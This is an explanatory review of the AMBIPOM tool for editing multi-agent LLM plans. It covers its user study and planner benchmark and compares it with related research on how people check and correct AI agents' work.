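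A revision can also follow the rule and still be wrong, because the rule applies to variable names, not values. If the new step 6 returns Atlanta's longitude as 84.4 instead of −84.4, it supplies lat_2 and lon_2 as required but places the city in Tibet.

The final answer is less protected than the intermediate results. No arrow leaves step 7, so distance_km is never part of a boundary. A planner can therefore rewrite step 7 to return miles without breaking any of the three requirements.

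The rule can even prevent a repair. When step 6 is missing, a user might select only step 7, because its inputs have no source. But the repair needs an arrow from step 4, which is outside the selection, and the rule doesn't allow the planner to add one. A flexible boundary, which He and colleagues also tested, lets the planner change the inputs and outputs of the selected part. The planner could then add the arrow, but its changes can also spread to steps that the user did not select.

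The instructions require the new part to have exactly one final step, but steps 5 and 6 of the complete plan run in parallel and both feed into step 7. A user who wants to revise both lookups at once is better off including step 7 as well, so that the new part has a single final step.

### Repairing the birthplace plan

Suppose again that step 6 is missing, so step 7 lacks the second city's coordinates. The counts below are illustrative. Selecting a step, filling in a field, drawing an arrow, pressing a button and writing a request of any length each count as one action.

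| Way | User's actions | Steps to reread afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Global feedback | 2 | All 7 |
| Targeted feedback | 4 | 3 |
| Assisted restructuring, with direct edits first | 6 | 2 |
| Direct edit | 9 | 1 |

With global feedback, the user could write: "Add a search step that takes city_2 from step 4 and returns lat_2 and lon_2. Connect both outputs to step 7. Leave all other steps unchanged." The user then checks the new step and its three arrows and compares the other six steps with their earlier versions. AMBIPOM's summary of a revision gives the number of steps and arrows created and lists the steps added or removed, so it may not reveal a reworded task. If the planner also changed step 1 to ask for the 1995–96 season, the plan would look complete but find Toni Kukoč instead of Anthony Mason.

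With targeted feedback, the user selects steps 4 and 7, so that the selection includes both ends of the missing link. The request could be: "Between these two steps, add a search step that takes city_2 and returns lat_2 and lon_2. Use both in the distance calculation." The planner returns the coordinate step and new versions of the birthplace and distance steps, and the user has to read all three. The distance step should still use lat_1 and lon_1 and return kilometres. The user doesn't need to reread steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, because the planner never received them.

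To repair the plan by direct edit, the user adds a step, writes "Look up the coordinates of the second city", assigns it to the search agent, and names the input city_2 and the outputs lat_2 and lon_2. The user then adds one arrow to carry city_2 from step 4 to the new step and two arrows to carry the coordinates to step 7. Afterwards, the user only has to check the new step, its variable names and its arrows.

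Duplicating step 5 saves some typing, but the user then has to change the task, the input and both outputs. If the copy still took city_1 as its input, it would return Miami's coordinates again, and the final answer would be 0 km.

Assisted restructuring cannot make this repair alone, because merging and splitting only rearrange work already in the plan, and the faulty plan does not include looking up the second city's coordinates. If the user auto-splits step 4 as written, the planner can only divide the task of finding a birthplace.

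The user therefore has to extend step 4 by hand before splitting it, by changing its task to "Find the second player's birthplace and look up its coordinates", replacing the output city_2 with lat_2, adding lon_2, and drawing two arrows to step 7. These five actions supply the missing inputs. The sixth, auto-split, is still useful because AMBIPOM's search agent writes one query per step, and a single query may not find both a birthplace and its coordinates. The user then checks that one of the new steps returns a city and that the other uses it.

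AMBIPOM can run steps individually, so after any of these repairs the user can run the new step and check whether it returns two plausible numbers before running step 7. If step 7 has already run, its result is out of date and the user has to run it again.

### The AMBIPOM interface

AMBIPOM shows a chat panel beside the plan graph, and both work on the same plan. The chat panel takes written requests and logs the user's manual edits. Each step in the graph is a card that shows its task, agent, inputs, outputs and status. After a step runs, its card also gives access to a trace, whose contents depend on the agent. For example, the search agent's trace contains its queries, the results and a summary, and the code agent's trace contains the program and its output.

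The documentation for Megagon Labs' *AMBIPOM* software gives "Rephrase this node to specify the year" as an example of a targeted request. According to the documentation, results vary between runs even at the setting meant to make the model least random. The toolbar has undo and redo buttons and can save a plan to a file, so a user can keep a copy before asking for a global rewrite.

Megagon Labs also warns that the code agent runs the programs it writes without a sandbox, so nothing isolates them from the rest of the computer. Running a plan to test an edit therefore carries some risk, and users should not run plans built from requests they do not trust.

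### What other tools let users change

AIPOM, the 2025 system by Kim and colleagues, already combined a chat panel with an editable graph. Users could send feedback on the whole plan and edit the graph directly, but they could not limit a written request to selected steps. Kim and colleagues listed merging, splitting and freezing steps as future work.

AIPOM has a Help button that completes or repairs a half-finished edit. In one demonstration, a plan for a word problem about full-price and discounted glasses has no step for calculating how many glasses there are of each kind. The user adds a step with a description and two outputs, then presses Help, and the planner fills in the rest. When the plan runs, one step multiplies by 60 instead of 60%, so the user reassigns that step to another agent and draws an arrow that was still missing.

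The same method could restore step 6 in five actions: adding a step, writing its task, naming two outputs and pressing Help. The planner is instructed to stay as close to the user's version as it can, which is stricter than AMBIPOM's instructions for global feedback. But it receives the whole plan and may change any of it, so the user still has to reread all seven steps.

Other tools let users edit different things. He et al. note that Cocoa, like Magentic-UI, lets users edit a list of steps, while AGDebugger lets them edit the messages that agents send each other. The *plan mode* in xAI's commercial coding agent shows the plan before building starts, and the user can request changes or comment on a selected line or range of lines. Such a comment shows which lines the user means, but a tool also needs a boundary rule to keep the other lines unchanged.

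In spreadsheets, correcting one step can make later steps wrong. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents PISTA, which lets a user send an instruction about the current step only. In an early design study, participants were still uncomfortable intervening this way because they could not predict how a change would affect later steps. PISTA therefore creates a new branch when an edit alters data or calculations that later steps depend on, and regenerates all the later steps in that branch. The user can switch between branches and compare the results. Regenerating the steps avoids leaving old results next to a new calculation, but it gives the user more to check.

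*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies editable plans to agents that operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. Plover's plan is an ordered list, divided at time *t* into completed steps *C*ₜ and pending steps *U*ₜ, so that *P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ). Every revision must satisfy *C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ, which means the planner can change only pending steps. Under this rule, a user who noticed Kukoč's name after step 1 had finished could not rewrite that step. The correction would have to be a new pending step that searches again.

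Plover's users can edit the plan, write guidance or draw on a screenshot, for instance to mark which of two similar menus the agent should open. The planner then proposes a change to one step, a short run of steps or everything still pending. The interface shows the current and proposed plans side by side with a summary of the differences, and the proposal takes effect only after the user approves it. AMBIPOM's summary helps less with comparing plans. Side-by-side displays still need careful design. In tests of an early Plover prototype with six people, one found the change labels sometimes inaccurate and said that different step numbers made the plans hard to compare.

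Venkatesan and colleagues tested whether such corrections can rescue failed runs, using 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had reportedly failed. Plover, which uses the same model, completed 12 of them without help. The lead researcher then reran the other 26, intervening about twice per task, and 17 succeeded fully and 6 partly. The researcher used written guidance in 12 tasks, marks on screenshots in 10 and plan edits in 6, sometimes combining them.

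Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an upper limit for ordinary users, because the person intervening was an expert on the system. They also did not repeat the 26 tasks without help for comparison. Some might have succeeded anyway, since 12 of the original 38 did so on a new run. In two of the three tasks that still failed, the plan was wrong from the start and the error spread through later steps. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some faults need to be corrected during planning, before there are any completed steps to preserve.

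## How users combined these ways in a study

To see which of the four ways people choose, He and colleagues gave 13 people possibly faulty plans to repair in two versions of AMBIPOM. The full version offered all four ways. The baseline had a similar layout but no targeted feedback, merging or splitting. It allowed only global feedback and simple direct edits, which earlier tools also offered.

The participants were volunteers from one industrial research lab in the United States. Nine used LLMs constantly and the other four used them daily. On a seven-point scale, they rated their familiarity with LLMs at 5.9 on average and their habit of verifying LLM output at 5.3.

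Each person answered eight questions, four in each version. The questions formed four pairs of similar difficulty, and each version received one question from each pair:

- the profit on a renovated house, or on a graded trading card
- the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players
- the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter or Game of Thrones books
- the mean tuition at the top five universities on the East or West Coast

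Participants had to revise the starting plan and use it to produce the right answer. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and the type of error in the plans. Seven people used the full version first and six used the baseline first, so practice and tiredness should have affected both versions about equally. Participants got a short demonstration and one practice task for each version, and the whole visit took between 70 and 171 minutes. The planner ran on GPT-4o and the agents on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

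### More ways to edit, but no better answers

| | Baseline | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37 of 52 (0.712) | 33 of 52 (0.635) |
| Plan completeness (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Turns per task | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of graph edits (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort of written requests (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
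| Graph edits matched intention (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Written requests matched intention (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The additional ways did not lead to better plans, although the researchers had predicted they would. With the full version, participants got four fewer answers right and their plans were slightly less complete.

With only 13 participants, He and colleagues compared averages and did not rely on significance tests. Success was 8 percentage points lower with the full version, but a rough calculation that treats all 104 tasks as independent gives a margin of about 18 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a 10-point increase to a 26-point decrease. The result gives no reason to expect the extra features to improve answers, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Participants also had more to learn in the full version and only one practice task in which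 to learn it.

A second hypothesis was that merging and splitting would be faster and less demanding than editing one item at a time. The prediction about speed failed, as tasks took about six seconds longer with the full version. Ratings of mental effort for graph edits fell by a total of six points across the 13 people. But people gave the full version a single rating for all graph edits, whether made by hand or with the model's help, so merging and splitting may have contributed little to the drop.

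He and colleagues conclude that their results support their third hypothesis, that targeted feedback would reduce the number of turns. Users took one fewer turn in about every five tasks, while the number of operations rose by half. The full version introduced targeted feedback together with merging and splitting, so any of the three could have reduced the turns. It is also unclear what the operations figure covers, because the exact mean, 45.357, cannot be an average over 52 tasks or 13 people.

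The completeness scores were too close to the maximum for a better tool to show much advantage. Graders gave one point for each of three essential steps. For the distance question, these were identifying the players, finding their birthplaces, and getting the coordinates and computing the distance. Over 52 tasks, participants lost 5 of 156 points with the baseline and 10 with the full version, but gave 15 and 19 wrong answers. Even if each lost point came from a different failed task, at least 19 of the 34 wrong answers came from plans with full marks. Those plans had the right steps, so the error must have been in something the rubric does not cover, such as a wrong input or a bad search result.

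The standard for a correct answer also varied. A profit had to match exactly, while a distance or a chapter count could be off by 10%. A tuition figure only had to look reasonable, meaning in the tens of thousands of dollars.

He and colleagues also compared tasks by the features participants used. Tasks with assisted restructuring had better plans and more correct answers than tasks with targeted feedback. They suggest that targeted feedback is harder to use because the user has to select the right steps and word the request. But participants chose the feature themselves, so they may have used targeted feedback for harder faults.

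Both versions let people inspect and change the plan, and no group saw only the final answer, so the study cannot show whether process-level supervision beats outcome-level supervision. The conference summary of the paper by He and colleagues says it shows that people can "effectively supervise" multi-agent plans, which is generous given that the experts got about two-thirds of the answers right.

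### Effort, control and risk

One participant said that editing the graph took more effort but had a predictable result, while writing a request was easy. The table shows this trade-off for all four ways. Its entries are qualitative and are based on participants' comments and on how each way works.

| Way | Effort to write | Control over the result | Risk of unwanted change | Burden of checking |
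|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global feedback | Low | Low | High, since any step may change | High, since the user has to reread the whole plan |
| Targeted feedback | Medium, since the user selects steps and words a request | Medium | Limited to the selected steps | Medium |
| Direct edit | High | High | Low, apart from the user's own mistakes | Low |
| Assisted restructuring | Very low, since the user selects steps and presses a button | Medium, since the model works out the details | Limited to the selected steps | Medium |

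Another participant compared global feedback to "rolling a dice" and avoided replanning entire graphs, worried that it could "blow up" the plan. AMBIPOM has an undo button, so users can easily reverse a rewrite that obviously ruins the plan. A small change that the user overlooks is more dangerous, because the user won't know to undo it.

Participants liked that direct edits did exactly what they wanted, but disliked the work of filling in fields, choosing variables, drawing arrows and tidying the layout. They reserved direct edits for small repairs when they already knew what was wrong, such as reconnecting an arrow or tightening a description. One participant asked for inputs and outputs to save automatically. Another wanted the plan to support loops so they wouldn't have to type the same change several times.

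Assisted restructuring was a popular compromise. Participants used auto-split to break up overloaded steps and auto-merge to remove redundant ones. One participant also used auto-split to get ideas when unsure how to continue. Participants rated assisted restructuring the easiest to use, at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for both kinds of written feedback and 5.2 for direct edits.

After both sessions, participants named the way they preferred:

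| Preferred way for | Global feedback | Targeted feedback | Direct edit | Assisted restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the plan's structure | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Changes of meaning, or unclear cases | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Changes overall | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The researchers had expected people to prefer assisted restructuring for structural changes and targeted feedback for changes of meaning. The first preference was fairly clear, but the second had a margin of only one vote. Changes of meaning often required new steps and arrows too. A participant who wanted to clarify a vague step might ask the planner to rewrite it, then correct the details by hand.

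Nobody chose direct edits as their overall favourite. In the earlier pilot by Kim and colleagues, however, nine people from an industrial lab preferred editing the graph to writing comments and found it less demanding. But pilot participants only had to begin a change, which the planner then completed, and they never had to approve the result. They therefore avoided both the tedious part of a direct edit and the checking that follows a model's change.

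The pilot suggests that a graph helps people notice faults. Each condition covered 36 reviews of flawed plans. Participants accepted eight plans as correct when they read them as text and commented in writing, four when they saw a graph and commented in writing, and none when they edited the graph. The pilot included no sound plans, so it could not measure how often people would have changed one.

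In both versions of AMBIPOM, people found written requests less demanding than graph edits but said the results matched their intentions less well. Because the same people rated both methods within each version, this is the most consistent pattern in the study. Still, a lower effort rating may not mean less work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that an AI assistant for understanding code increased workload at every code size and level of experience, even though such assistants are designed to feel easy. It attributes the increase to people having to manage the assistant and compare its output with their own understanding, in addition to doing the original task.

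### How a repair usually went

Participants rarely used only one method during a task. They typically made a broad change with a written request, then fixed the details on the graph and ran the plan again.

Ten of the 13 users reviewed the plan first, going through the graph step by step and removing what seemed unnecessary, then ran it once it looked right. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Running early can expose a bad search result that no review of the plan would reveal, provided the user looks at the result. This strategy carried little risk in the study because the agents only looked things up and calculated, and did not send emails or make payments that might need to be reversed.

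The task also affected how people worked. For questions about tuition and books, which involve several similar lookups, participants often wrote requests to break up a step. For the birthplace question, they did more by hand, copying steps, drawing arrows and checking intermediate results.

Participants wrote 178 messages. All 97 in the baseline were global requests, while the full version had 39 global and 42 targeted requests. They averaged fewer than two messages per task, compared with about 30 operations per task in the baseline. So most operations took place on the graph, even though nobody preferred to edit it by hand.

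Of the 178 messages, 169 were commands, such as to split a step or use a particular step's output. The other nine described a fault and asked the planner to correct it, mostly while participants were debugging a wrong result. A command leaves less for the planner to infer, but it relies on the user having found the right fix. Nine fault descriptions are too few to show which kind of message works better.

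The tuition question can illustrate such a cycle. The details are invented, but the moves are ones that the researchers observed. Suppose the starting plan has three steps:

| Step | Agent | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | List the top five universities on the East Coast | university_list |
| 2 | Search | Find the resident tuition at every university in university_list | tuition_list |
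| 3 | Math | Calculate the mean of tuition_list | mean_tuition |

A user who starts by reviewing the plan notices that step 2 asks for five figures at once. The search agent writes only one query per step, so it will probably miss some of them. The user selects steps 2 and 3 and writes, "Look up the tuition for each university in a separate step, then average the five results." The planner returns five search steps, which all take university_list from step 1, and a new averaging step.

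The user reads the new steps and finds that the last two searches both cover the fourth university. A second written request could fix this, but the planner might also reword steps that were fine, so the user changes "fourth" to "fifth" by hand and runs the plan.

Four searches return a figure, but the fifth finds no information, so the agent returns an empty result as instructed. The user opens the trace, sees that the query was too vague, and rewords the task to ask for undergraduate tuition in the current academic year. The next run produces all five figures and their mean.

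The cycle takes two turns and one written request. Changing "fourth" to "fifth" takes a few seconds, but the user has to read all six new steps to find the mistake. If the user missed it, the plan would count one university twice and leave another out. The mean would still be in the tens of thousands of dollars, so it could pass the study's check for a reasonable answer.

### Trust and the decline in checking

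He and colleagues report that participants trusted assisted restructuring more and checked results less as they used it. The researchers call this a "trust-fatigue paradox". The evidence for the rise in trust is weak because it compares answers to two different questions.

Before the tasks, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust LLM-generated information to be accurate" at an average of 3.62 out of 7. After using the full version, they rated their trust in auto-merge and auto-split to make appropriate changes at an average of 5.54. These ratings don't show that trust rose, because the researchers didn't ask the same question before and after. A participant could have held both views from the start, since a model that often gets facts wrong may still be good at dividing one step into two, and the user can see the result immediately.

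The researchers observed that participants checked less as the session went on, but they did not count checks. Early on, participants recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results and traces. In the second half, they hurried to finish and sometimes accepted plausible results without looking at the steps behind them. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which is believable in visits of up to nearly three hours. But participants may also have learned which results needed checking, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. They also checked less when they considered a change low-risk, which can be a sensible way to save effort.

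*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a way to measure such a decline, by tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. In AMBIPOM, researchers could compare how often participants opened a trace, undid a revision or corrected it before running the plan in the first and last tasks. They would also need to plant errors, because people should disagree less anyway if the planner makes fewer mistakes. Megagon Labs' public release lists the prototype and the benchmark data but no user study logs, so outsiders can't use it to make this comparison.

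In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors and recorded participants' checks. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one failed the supplied tests, and one passed them despite a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

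They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In both rounds, about 91% did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but their checks became more effective. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. In the second round, more people ran a test that could reveal the defect, and more of them understood the result.

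Checking therefore does not have to get worse as a session goes on, at least in a shorter study where people learn what they have missed. The AMBIPOM study did not give such feedback between its sessions. Every participant in *Looks Fine to Me* received feedback, so the improvement might also come from practice.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unresolved. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failed test and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

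In everyday use, people accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which argues for fewer manual approvals. This could reflect habit, harmless requests or both. People who give fewer approvals can also pay closer attention at other times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

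### From writing changes to checking them

He and colleagues conclude that richer ways of editing shift effort from writing changes to verifying them and fitting them into the plan. Their measurements only partly support this. Participants performed 50% more operations with the full version, though they should have needed fewer if the effort had simply shifted. Some of these operations may have been repairs to the planner's changes, but the totals don't separate repairs from other edits, and the researchers didn't measure reading time. The conclusion rests more on their observations and on participants' comments, such as one request to see the visual difference after each revision.

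*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a similar shift, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents. One said that after each request for a fix, "you have to review it again", because the agent might have changed other parts of the code, as a planner might after global feedback. To save time, several developers judged the agent's work by its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. In the AMBIPOM study, more than half of the wrong answers came from plans with full marks, so this shortcut would have missed many of them.

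In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), programmers described verifying and justifying AI output because they remained accountable for it. One said that AI had made the work harder, partly because being able to do more creates pressure to do more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, also found that they shifted from creating code to verifying it, though they reported less effort on routine work. A seven-step plan takes far less time to read than a large code change, so checking a plan may be less of a burden.

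The design proposals from He and colleagues mainly aim to make this checking easier:

- Before a revision takes effect, the tool would show how it changes the steps and arrows, especially at the boundary, and test whether the new part fits.
- Automatic checks triggered by risk would warn about disconnected steps and about inputs that do not match outputs.
- The tool would suggest requests suited to the selected steps, point out likely follow-up repairs and offer to make them with one click.
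- Separate panels would display outputs that do not fit on a step's card, such as tables, images and differences between two versions of a program.

The study tested none of these. Warnings about missing inputs would work as well at the end of a long session as at the start. In the tuition example, a preview would draw attention to the six new steps, but the user would still have to notice that two of them are about the same university.

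A tool that issues warnings may also lead people to treat no warning as approval. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the supplied tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A plan checker should therefore list what it has checked, such as whether every input has a source, and what it has not, such as whether those sources are right. One-click repairs carry a similar risk, because a tired user may accept another change they did not write.

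The risk-triggered checks that He and colleagues give as examples detect structural faults without assessing how much harm a fault could do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a conceptual paper, recommends focusing human attention on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect people other than the user. Under that rule, a step that sends money would wait for the user's approval even if all its inputs matched, while a disconnected step in a draft budget would need only a warning.

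## How reliably a planner carries out a requested change

In the user study, a wrong answer could come from the user's request or from how the planner handled it. He and colleagues also tested the planner, again running on GPT-4o, without users. They damaged correct plans in known ways, gave the planner a written request to undo the damage, and compared the result with the original plan.

### The benchmark

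The benchmark starts from 200 correct plans. Fifty of them solve word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions. The other 150 answer questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted and the researchers checked, in the same lookup patterns as the user study's questions. Every plan has at least five steps and five arrows. Damaging them in seven ways gave 1,150 items:

| Request to the planner | What the researchers had done to the plan | Items |
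|---|---|---|
| Add a step | Removed it | 200 |
| Reword a step | Changed its task description | 200 |
| Assign another agent | Changed the agent | 200 |
| Merge consecutive steps | Split one step into a sequence | 200 |
| Merge parallel steps | Split one step into parallel ones | 200 |
| Split a step into a sequence | Merged consecutive steps | 100 |
| Split a step into parallel ones | Merged parallel steps | 50 |

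The main measures are easiest to see on the birthplace plan, with step 6 missing:

- Integration success is the share of revisions that the system can fit into the plan. A new step 6 that returns its coordinates as a single pair fails, for example.
- Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes to steps and arrows that would turn the revised graph into the correct one. If the planner restores step 6 but omits the arrow that brings it city_2, the distance is 1.
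- Plan stability is again the share of steps outside the target that stay the same.
- Execution accuracy is the share of revised plans that give the right final answer when they run. If 43 of 50 do, it is 0.86. He and colleagues measured it only on the arithmetic problems.

The last three measures leave out revisions that failed to integrate. Graph edit distance also ignores the text of the steps, so a restored step 6 that looked up the wrong city could still score a perfect 0.

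### Whole plans, parts of plans and lists of edits

He and colleagues compared global feedback, targeted feedback with a fixed boundary, and two further conditions:

- Targeted feedback with the full plan: the planner could consult the whole plan but still rewrote only the selected steps.
- Edit sequence: the planner received the whole plan and wrote a list of edits, which a program applied one at a time. The researchers tested this only on the 250 arithmetic items.

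| Condition | Integration success | Execution accuracy (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Global feedback | 1,150 of 1,150 | 0.840 |
| Targeted feedback | 1,122 of 1,150 | 0.545 |
| Targeted feedback with the full plan | 1,134 of 1,150 | 0.657 |
| Edit sequence | 197 of 250 | 0.553 |

Global feedback always integrates because the planner replaces the entire plan, so nothing has to be reattached. The reported accuracy of edit sequences is overstated because it excludes 53 sequences that contained an invalid edit. The published rates imply 109 correct answers, or 0.436 of all 250 items. The same correction lowers the accuracy of targeted feedback only slightly, to 0.536.

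The averages combine requests that nearly always worked with requests that nearly always failed:

| Request | Global | Targeted | Targeted with full plan | Edit sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Reword a step | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Assign another agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
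| Merge parallel steps | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |

Each figure is based on at most 50 runs, so a difference of a few points means little. Rewording a step worked about equally well in all four conditions. Adding a step or merging parallel steps worked reliably only with global feedback.

When edit sequences assigned another agent, every revised graph matched the correct one and the wording was practically identical, but accuracy was only 0.860. The remaining errors probably arose while the agents were carrying out the plan, so 0.860 is probably close to the best these agents can achieve.

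### Why partial revisions went wrong

Mismatched boundaries are the most visible cause of targeted revisions failing to integrate. Of the 28 that failed, 26 were requests to add a step. As with the missing step 6, a fixed boundary can rule out an arrow that the new step needs. Giving the planner the full plan reduced the failures from 28 to 16.

However, most bad revisions integrated into the plan. The published rates imply that 4 of the 250 targeted revisions on arithmetic problems failed to integrate, while 112 integrated but led to a wrong answer. Some of those 112 would have failed even with a perfect plan, but a tool that checks only whether the parts connect would have approved them all.

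Missing context is a more important cause. When the planner had the full plan, accuracy rose from 0.128 to 0.378 for adding a step and from 0.020 to 0.400 for merging parallel steps. AMBIPOM's plans store the numbers from a question in the steps that use them, so removing a step can remove its numbers. Suppose a plan calculates the profit from a concert, and the missing step multiplied 40 tickets by £12. A planner that receives only the next step, which subtracts the cost of hiring the hall, cannot recover the number of tickets sold. AMBIPOM's interface supplies the conversation only when feedback is global. If the benchmark did the same, part of the gap on missing steps reflects access to the original question.

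Giving the planner the full plan did not help with every request. Accuracy on assigning another agent fell from 0.800 to 0.720, and the graph edit distance for rewording a step rose from 0.185 to 0.590. The planner apparently changed links in the plan when asked only to reword a step.

An early error in a sequence of edits can make later edits invalid. To merge steps 3 and 5, a planner might create a new step, move the old steps' arrows to it and then delete the old steps. If it deletes step 3 first, a later edit that refers to step 3 can't be applied. The pattern of failures is consistent with this. Edit sequences were invalid for 23 of 50 merges of consecutive steps and 14 of 50 merges of parallel steps, but for none of the 50 changes of agent. Only 10 of the 27 valid sequences for merging consecutive steps produced a plan with the right answer.

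Unlike a rewritten plan, which shows only the end result, an edit sequence lists each change in order, so a reviewer can find the one that went wrong. Edit sequences are only slightly less accurate than rewritten plans for rewording a step or changing an agent, although 7 of the 50 rewording sequences were invalid.

Checking each edit as the planner makes it could limit how much errors compound. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *FlowSteer* (2026), a model changes a workflow one edit at a time and receives the result of a syntax check before making the next edit. *ComfySearch* (2026) applies an edit only if it is valid for the current graph. Such checks catch an arrow to a deleted step, but not a valid edit that the user didn't ask for.

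### What happened when boundaries could change

More revisions integrated successfully when the boundary was flexible, meaning the planner could change the inputs and outputs of the selected part. For adding a step, integration success rose from 87% to 90%, and to 94.5% when the planner also had the full plan. But average accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 0.545 to 0.187. Accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.100 for merging consecutive steps and hardly changed for adding a step, at 0.130.

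Parallel splits changed most. Their average graph edit distance rose from 0.16 to 17.18 with a written request and from 0.40 to 17.22 with auto-split.

The likely reason is that parallel steps have many connections to the rest of the plan. Suppose the correct plan looks up tuition at five universities in five parallel steps, each with one arrow coming in and one going out, so that ten arrows cross the boundary of the selection. A planner that is free to rename the inputs and outputs can get all ten wrong, and fixing them takes at least ten changes. Stability remained at 1.000, which means the steps outside the selection kept their content, so the errors must have been in the new steps and the arrows. With the full plan available, the distance was only 0.84, which suggests that the planner needs information about the steps it is connecting to.

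All 50 parallel splits came from questions about top-five lists, and similar plans are likely to lead to the same mistake. The figure of 17 may therefore reflect one recurring error in one kind of plan.

### Does the scope of feedback explain the gap?

The comparison between global and targeted requests also changed how steps were identified. Global requests used step numbers, while targeted requests deliberately avoided them and referred to the selected region. A planner that receives "merge steps 3 and 4" has less to interpret than one that receives "merge these". In code editing, ambiguous references can cause errors by themselves. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 search-and-replace edits failed because the text to be replaced appeared in several places, and a format with line numbers avoided the problem.

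Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Auto-merge uses no written request from the user, and its fixed instruction to turn the selection into exactly one step is hard to misread, but it got none of the parallel merges right on the arithmetic problems. Edit sequences also did much worse than global feedback, even though they used numbered requests and the full plan. To separate the effect of scope from that of wording, researchers would have to give both kinds of feedback the same numbered request.

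In one respect the test favoured targeted feedback, because the benchmark supplied the right steps to select.

The measures have limits too. Graph edit distance compares a revision with one original plan, so it penalises a different but workable division of a step. This may be why auto-split, which receives no instruction about where to divide the step, scored worse than a written request to split. He and colleagues also compared the wording of the revised and original steps, but almost all the scores were above 0.97, even for added steps that produced wrong answers. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on 44,757 damaged workflows and found that none detected every kind of damage.

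### How much protection targeting buys

Targeted feedback with a fixed boundary had, by design, a stability of 1.000 for every type of request. Global feedback had no such restriction, but its stability was still between 0.973 and 1.000, and it changed about 1.5% of the steps outside the target, averaged over all items. The fixed boundary therefore adds little protection on average, and on the arithmetic problems it came with a drop in accuracy of almost 30 percentage points.

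He and colleagues report only average stability, which does not show how the unwanted changes were distributed. Stability would be 0.98 if 49 plans out of 50 kept every step that wasn't meant to change and one plan kept none, but also if many plans each had one slightly reworded step. The users who feared that a global rewrite would ruin their plan were worried about the first pattern.

Evidence from document editing suggests that rare, large failures are a concern. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make an edit and then reverse it, so any difference from the original was an error. Most rounds were nearly perfect, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more out of 100, and these accounted for about 80% of the total damage. After a single edit and its reversal, 77% of GPT-4o's runs had such a loss, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4,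 a 2026 model. The documents were thousands of words long, so these rates are probably much too high for a seven-step plan.

Even if the text of later steps stays the same, they can behave differently because they use whatever a revised step returns. In Mao, Wang and colleagues' *Local Edits, Global Ripples* (2026), an edit to the tool-use section of an agent's instructions also changed how the agent found resources and validated its work later in the task.

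### Repairing plans that were already faulty

In the main benchmark, each plan has one known defect and a request that describes how to fix it. He et al. also tried to repair the 51 faulty but readable plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.4 simulated the user, giving the feedback and, for targeted feedback, choosing which steps to revise.

| Type of question | Faulty plans | Right after global feedback | Right after targeted feedback |
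|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Chain of lookups | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookups for a given list | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Lookups for a top-five list | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 1 |

Global feedback did far better, but it still left 31 of the 51 plans without a right answer (counts calculated from the published accuracy rates). Many of the plans had several connected defects, so rewriting one region could not fix them.

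He and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback put targeted revision at a disadvantage. The model giving the feedback had to identify the faulty region as well as describe a repair, and it was worse at this than at describing problems with the whole plan. A person who can run a step and look at its result might choose the region better. The test therefore shows that a model is poor at directing partial repairs, but it is weak evidence of how well a skilled user would direct them.

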